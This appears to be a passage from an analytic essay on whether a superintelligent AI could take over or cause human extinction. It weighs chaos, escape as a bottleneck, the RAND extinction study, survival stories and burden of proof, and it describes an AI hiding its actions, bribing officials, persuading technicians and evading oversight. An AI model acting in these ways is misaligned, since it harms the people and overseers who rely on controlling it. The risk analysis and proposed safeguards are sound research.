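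Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useful until the error is about 1,000 times its starting size. The forecast is then useful for about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Instruments a thousand times as precise would add ten more days, and instruments a million times as precise would add twenty. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing the starting error to zero, so a superintelligence with perfect knowledge of physics would still be limited in how far ahead it could forecast.

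This matters for takeover if human decisions are chaotic. Single neurons and small groups of them can behave chaotically in some conditions, but scientists don't know whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny differences into different decisions. If it does, a superintelligence might be unable to predict what a particular minister will decide next month. It might still predict what people will do on average, as we can predict the climate better than the weather. But it couldn't use an average to work out which of the ten technicians in the earlier example to approach first.

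A defender can answer that the system doesn't need to predict what it can steer. A good pinball player has no idea where the ball will be after ten bounces, but she keeps it in play by staying ready with the flippers. Correcting errors as they appear can greatly improve the odds of success. If a plan has 20 steps and each works with probability 0.95, the whole plan works with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the system can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same chance of success, each step works with probability 0.9975 and the whole plan with probability of about 0.95.

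The reply is strong, and it means chaos is no general defence against an intelligent opponent. But to steer, the system has to keep watching and acting, which is harder if it also has to hide. Each time it checks whether a bribed official has done his job, it sends another message that somebody might read. The other side can also be unpredictable on purpose, for instance by rolling dice to decide which computers to inspect each night. Chaos is therefore a bigger obstacle to a plan that must run in secret for months than to one the system can correct openly. It is little obstacle to a system that only wants to do damage and doesn't mind exactly what happens afterwards.

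### Is one working route enough?

Another argument for leaving the route open is that a superintelligence would have many routes and would need only one to work. Suppose there are five, each with a 0.1 chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the chance that at least one works is 0.41. With fifty such routes, it would be above 0.99. A sceptic who examines the routes one at a time and dismisses each as unlikely could therefore be badly wrong about the chance that at least one works.

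Now suppose that every route first requires the system to escape from its developer, which it manages with probability 0.2, and that after an escape each route works independently with probability 0.5. Each route still has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of working, so anyone who examined them separately would get the same numbers as before. But the chance that at least one works is now only 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 0.19. Even fifty routes would raise it only to about 0.2, the chance of escaping, because extra routes don't help a system that never escapes.

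The defender may think that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape. If the probability of escape is 0.95, and we lower each route's chance of success after escape so that its overall chance stays at 0.1, the total goes back up to about 0.41. The disagreement is then about escape, which is a narrower question than takeover and one people can partly test. Both totals assume the system can try every route or can tell beforehand which will work. If it has to choose blindly and a single failure gets it deleted, its chance of success is 0.1 with or without the bottleneck.

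Asking for routes also risks making people think the list is complete. A detailed story about a system that bribes a certain official and takes over a certain factory is less likely to be true than the general claim it illustrates, since each added detail could be false. As with the blackout plan, refuting the story may barely weaken the claim. In Jerusalem, masters with an extra rook lost to complications they couldn't have listed before the game, although Kaufman thinks players of their strength can usually spot such complications if they have enough time.

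We can include unlisted routes in the arithmetic. Suppose the five listed routes have a combined chance of 0.19, and we add an independent 0.1 chance that some route nobody has thought of would work without an escape. The total is then 1 − 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.27. If every unlisted route also required an escape, the total could not exceed 0.2, however many there were.

A bottleneck therefore limits even routes that nobody has imagined, which refuting stories one by one can't do. But it is hard for the sceptic to show that every route passes through the bottleneck. A system wouldn't have to escape to take over, for example, if an army had put it in charge of its drones.

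### RAND's attempt to name the routes

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about the danger. The team doubted that estimates such as a 0 to 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 were much use to policymakers, so they looked for ways AI could cause extinction, a search that the chess argument implies is pointless.

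They asked whether an AI could wipe out every human being, and set aside whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation didn't count. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even detonating all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. They judged a deliberately caused pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, with isolated communities as the main obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but they thought a deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet much further could.

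Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but not impossible. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding it unlikely at present that AI could do this on its own. In the report, three sceptics worked through the details and could not rule out two routes, although sceptics sometimes expect such details to show that takeover stories are implausible.

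They also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for as long as necessary, and keep operating without human support. They thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

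Each of the four requirements limits the probability of extinction by any route that depends on it. Someone who gives a system a 0.2 chance of hiding for long enough can't give it more than a 0.2 chance of causing extinction by a route that requires hiding. The first requirement concerns the system's goals, so a claim about power alone depends only on the other three.

The requirements are less certain to hold for routes the team didn't study. A system that took all the farmland for its own purposes could starve everyone without aiming for extinction. An attack that killed everybody at once would leave nothing for the system to do afterwards, so it wouldn't have to survive without people. The team included that requirement because they expected survivors. Their hypothesis was also about what people can describe, which is where the chess argument is strongest. If they had failed to describe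 a plausible scenario, they would have learned something about the three routes they studied but little about the others.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to the study's starting point. It argues that humanity would first lose control, and that the AI could then take as long as it liked, even billions of years, to carry out whatever plan it had. The AI would no longer have to hide and could spend centuries looking for remote communities, so their isolation would not protect them.

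This is a good objection to assuming that anyone who survives the first attack is safe. It also shifts the whole difficulty to explaining how humans would lose control, which the RAND study didn't try to do. The system would have to win control and keep it before it could take its time over anything else.

The bottlenecks also depend on which outcome is being predicted. Loss of control requires a different set of abilities from those on RAND's list. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that the systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. RAND also lists hiding and access to physical systems. Unlike RAND's list, this one leaves out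 surviving without people, presumably because a system could take control of a society that went on working for it.

Other researchers would skip the routes altogether. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing AI with indicators derived from models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists are used to predicting which species will displace another without foreseeing individual encounters between animals. In the textbook model of two competing species, species A displaces species B if B cannot grow when A is at its full population, but A can still grow when B is at its full population. But an ecologist does have to know which two species are competing and where, because grey squirrels that drive red squirrels out of an oak wood may fail to do so in a pine forest.

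## Who has to prove what

Many of the conversion assumptions behind a takeover claim are hard to confirm or refute because no superintelligence has ever opposed a government. An ecologist studying whether grey squirrels displace red ones, by contrast, can check what has happened in other pine forests. People who disagree about takeover often end up arguing about the burden of proof, which is the question of who has to supply evidence and whose view stands if there isn't any.

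### Two rules for missing evidence

Baldwin faced a similar problem with states. He asked which working assumption about the fungibility of political resources would be most useful to analysts over the next decade, because he didn't treat fungibility as a yes-or-no question. He recommended assuming that a resource works only in particular situations unless evidence shows that it works more widely. Under that assumption, someone who claims that a large army helps a country in talks about fishing rights would have to show how.

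He thought Keohane and Nye put the burden of proof on the other side, although they too doubted that power was very fungible. He quoted them as saying that one of the most important tasks was to understand "the exceptions and limitations" to hypotheses that assume fungibility. An analyst who followed this approach would expect the country with the larger army to do well in the fishing talks until somebody found a reason it wouldn't.

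The choice of rule matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose one analyst starts with a probability of 0.2 that armies help in fishing talks, and another starts with 0.8. Each result they find from past talks is twice as likely if armies help as if they don't. After one case their probabilities are 0.33 and 0.89. After ten cases both are above 0.99. There are no past cases of superintelligence, so people can easily end the argument with the same views they started with.

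Baldwin based his rule partly on cases such as the American failure in Vietnam and the effect of the Arab oil embargo, and partly on his colleagues' tendency to exaggerate fungibility often and the importance of the setting hardly ever. Correcting a common mistake is a sensible aim for a profession, but that tendency isn't evidence about how fungible any particular resource is. Someone who thinks officials dismiss AI risk too readily could use the same reasoning to recommend the opposite assumption.

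Baldwin's evidence came from weapons and oil, and it may not apply to intelligence, which is more likely to be useful nearly everywhere. Under his rule, a defender of takeover claims can still argue that intelligence is this widely useful, but has to support the claim. The fact that the same AI model can be good at both persuasion and hacking is some evidence for it.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues deliberately put the burden of proof on sceptics. People tend to object that stories about AI destroying humanity are speculative. Cappelen and colleagues reply that stories in which humanity survives may be speculative too, and ask sceptics to say which one they believe. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of the four survival stories, one of these premises is false.

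| Survival story | False premise | What saves humanity | Main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | First | The science is too hard | Progress has been rapid, with a lot of money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | First | People ban the research | Developers are in a race that no one of them can stop |
| Alignment | Second | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy us | They will compete with us for resources and resist our control |
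| Oversight | Second | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks of failure add up over thousands of years |

They estimate the risk by multiplying together the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent for each story, the risk is about 66 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent, the risk is 0.01 per cent.

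Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties in the table make 90 per cent unreasonable, and they conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance must give alignment and oversight a combined 75 per cent chance to keep the risk down to 5 per cent.

### Superintelligent but not powerful enough

Humanity might also survive because a superintelligence never gets enough factories, weapons or human helpers to destroy humanity. This could happen even if nobody bans superintelligence, researchers build one, its goals lead it to try, and nobody can reliably detect and disable it.

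In the taxonomy, this counts as a failure of the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" by the outcome a system could bring about, so a system that could never threaten humanity's survival isn't extremely powerful, however intelligent it is. But neither plateau story describes this case, since there was no ban and the science of building a superintelligence wasn't too hard.

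Their discussion of the technical plateau is mainly about whether anyone can build a superintelligent system. They consider the suggestion that superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing. They reply that AI systems might improve themselves, and that AI performance has so far risen predictably with computing power. Even if all of this is true, the system could still fail for lack of factories. A reader who concludes that a technical plateau is unlikely may therefore accept the first premise without having considered whether intelligence would produce the power that premise requires.

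They do say that people might put millions of human-level systems in control of much of the economy and many weapons, in which case AI wouldn't run short of factories. But that depends on what companies and armies decide to do, which a forecast of how intelligent AI will become doesn't settle.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered several critics in December 2025, and one answer shows how easily this question can be overlooked. Rory Svarc had pointed out that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. They reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. They say this starts to break down in superintelligent scenarios, because it isn't clear that humanity could deter AIs "vastly more powerful than humans". Going from "superintelligent" to "vastly more powerful" requires assuming that intelligence converts into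 power. They can fairly assume this here, because the alignment story begins after the first premise is already true. But anyone estimating how likely the first premise is then has to consider whether people could deter the system.

Their original paper also mentions a story of "incredible good luck", in which very powerful systems happen to fail every time they try to destroy us. They think such luck would eventually run out. For example, if the chance of disaster were 1 per cent per decade, humanity would have only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years.

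A permanent obstacle is different from bad luck because trying again doesn't help. If a system needs a chip factory and can't get control of one, its hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as its first. But Cappelen and colleagues are considering a few thousand years, and very few obstacles would last that long while people automated their factories and AI kept improving. A superintelligent system that isn't powerful enough is therefore much more plausible over the next twenty years than over the next three thousand.

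### Is the list complete?

The journal *Philosophy of AI* invited replies to the survival stories while the paper was still a preprint. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile and beyond anyone's control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it.

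Dung's example is a special case of superintelligence without enough power, in which other AI systems prevent each system from causing a catastrophe. He compares it to the reason no human has caused such a catastrophe so far, which is that no individual is capable of it and a large group who wanted to would struggle to coordinate. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this kind of case as a limiting case of oversight, but their definition of oversight requires people to detect and disable the dangerous systems.

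Dung argues that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because leaving out a survival story makes the risk look higher than it is. The traditional method, which starts from ways AI could cause a catastrophe, gives a lower bound because it may leave out some of those ways. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

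Both bounds depend on getting the listed stories right. Someone who gives alignment a 0.9 chance when the right figure is 0.3 will estimate the risk at a seventh of what it should be, and adding more survival stories will lower the estimate further.

Dung also explains that adding a story called "any other way of surviving" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of a collection of stories without some idea of what is in it. So a sceptic who says that a superintelligence would run into some obstacle has to say what the obstacle is and why the system couldn't get round it. Dung thinks neither side can take its own view as the default, and that each should be confident only if it has strong arguments.

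In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's example as a fifth survival story but doubt that a world with many superintelligent systems is clearly safer. The friendly systems might be weaker than the hostile ones or unable to protect us from them. They also agree "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list could be incomplete, but it would be strange if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

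This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. We know why people miss parties because we have seen many people miss them, but nobody has seen a civilisation deal with superintelligence. A list of ways to survive it could easily omit an important one, quite possibly that the superintelligence fails to turn its intelligence into enough power.

Including it can matter a lot. Suppose a sceptic gives it a 40 per cent chance, given that the four original stories have failed. That would lower the estimated risk from about 6 per cent to about 4 for someone who gave each of those stories a 50 per cent chance, and from 66 per cent to 39, still very high, for someone who gave each of them 10 per cent. But 40 per cent may be too high. If oversight has already failed, people can't reliably catch the system, so one of the main obstacles to its gaining power is gone.

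### Preparing for the worst

Some people would say that the uncertainty hardly matters because we should prepare for the worst anyway. Baldwin criticised this idea in military planning, where its supporters wanted governments to focus on what other countries could do rather than what they intended.

Preparing for the worst often works with money, because savings large enough to survive a financial catastrophe can also pay a chemist's bill. Baldwin argues that political resources are much less fungible, so preparing for the worst can leave a country worse prepared for less severe dangers. A country that stores enough food for a seven-year famine will find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food aid. One that prepares to live without trade may weaken its position in trade talks. A government may therefore protect itself against a severe but unlikely disaster and leave itself exposed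 to a milder, more likely one.

Extinction is much worse than losing a trade dispute, and nobody could recover from it. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by ten points. With 8 billion people alive, the precaution prevents 80 million deaths on average and causes one million. It would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by only 0.02 points.

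Irreversibility also weakens Baldwin's rule about evidence. He was willing to change his working assumption as evidence of fungibility came in. That is reasonable when a mistake leads to a bad forecast or even a lost war, because analysts can still learn from it. After a permanent takeover, nobody could correct the mistake.

But the severity of extinction doesn't help us decide which precautions reduce its chance. Baldwin's example of preparing for a nuclear first strike is a problem for worst-case planners because such preparation may weaken deterrence and so make nuclear war more likely. Similarly, if a government moved all advanced AI into one heavily guarded laboratory, it might make escape less likely, but it would also remove the rival systems that protect people in Dung's story, so no other AI could stop a system that got control of the laboratory.

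Preparing for smaller dangers could also leave us exposed to the worst one. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody stops AI research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't endorse causing accidents, but they suggest that safety researchers should be ready to use them to win support for a ban.

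### How much risk is too much?

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), another reply to Cappelen and colleagues, Kate Vredenburgh considers whether the precautionary principle would justify a ban. Very roughly, the principle tells decision-makers to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. It may seem ideal for a technology with great benefits and a small chance of killing everyone.

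Vredenburgh objects that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together. For example, suppose governments won't accept more than a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and each new AI system adds 0.05 per cent. Each system is within the limit on its own, but if developers release 200 of them, the total risk is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Vredenburgh thinks the principle would probably favour caution if applied to the whole series, but if applied to each system, it might require people to go ahead because the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny. Given how politicians have dealt with climate change, she doubts that they would judge the series as a whole.

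Cappelen and colleagues reply that a perfect decision-maker would avoid this mistake. Each year of AI development makes society more dependent on AI and harder to turn back, so she would count some of the later risk against this year's decision. She would also know that if the yearly risk keeps rising, it must eventually cross the limit. They admit that it may be hard in practice to tell when this has happened. Vredenburgh had already raised the related problem that the limit itself is probably vague, so no single system will seem to push the risk over it.

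Vredenburgh also borrows a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, and accumulative ones, such as a financial crisis. Before a financial crisis, banks gradually become more fragile and more dependent on one another, and then a shock they could once have absorbed spreads through all of them. No single bank brings down the economy. If AI made society fragile in this way, a catastrophe might not require any one system to have power over everybody. There might also be few accidents beforehand to warn people. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well society's institutions would withstand sudden shocks, much as central banks test banks.

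### Believing in takeover and guarding against it

Someone can justify a precaution against takeover without showing that takeover is likely. A family can sensibly buy a smoke alarm without expecting a fire or knowing where one would start, but they do need to know that fires make smoke, and to put the alarm where the smoke will reach it. Different details are needed to show that a precaution is justified, that takeover is likely, or that takeover is very unlikely.

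| Claim | What it should specify | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is likely | Who takes over, from whom, on which issues, by when and with what starting resources | Reasons to think the conversion assumptions are true, or that at least one of many routes would work |
| Takeover is very unlikely | The same details | An obstacle that would stop nearly every route for the whole period, or good reason to doubt the system would try |
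| This precaution is justified | Which step it would block, who would carry it out and what it would cost | Reasons to think the danger is real enough and that the precaution would reduce it |

A sceptic may be right that nobody has shown a superintelligence could defeat every government. But if she also says the chance is below one in a million, she is making a strong claim of her own, and she needs evidence for it beyond the lack of support for the opposing claim.

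A bare possibility isn't enough to justify a precaution either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* acknowledges that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. But it says governments have to set priorities, and gives an alien invasion as an example of something they don't worry much about. There is more reason to worry about an AI takeover than an alien invasion, since companies are trying to build superintelligence and AI agents have already broken into a real company. How much more a government needs to know before taking a precaution depends partly on how expensive the precaution is.

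A laboratory could require two technicians to approve any new internet connection for an AI system. If each has an independent 0.3 chance of being persuadable, a system that approached a single pair would have only a 0.09 chance of persuading both. The rule would add little burden and would also help against ordinary criminals, so the laboratory could justify it even if takeover were very unlikely. It would also limit any route to takeover that required a new connection, including routes nobody had listed.

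A worldwide ban on advanced AI would guard against many more routes, but it would also give up much of the benefit of AI, so its supporters need stronger evidence that the danger is serious. They also need to explain how the ban would come about. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if workers' protests led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China might carry on, and that discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. The claim that campaigners could bring about a worldwide ban is therefore also a claim about power, and Baldwin would ask which governments they could persuade, by what means, and how long those governments would keep to the ban.
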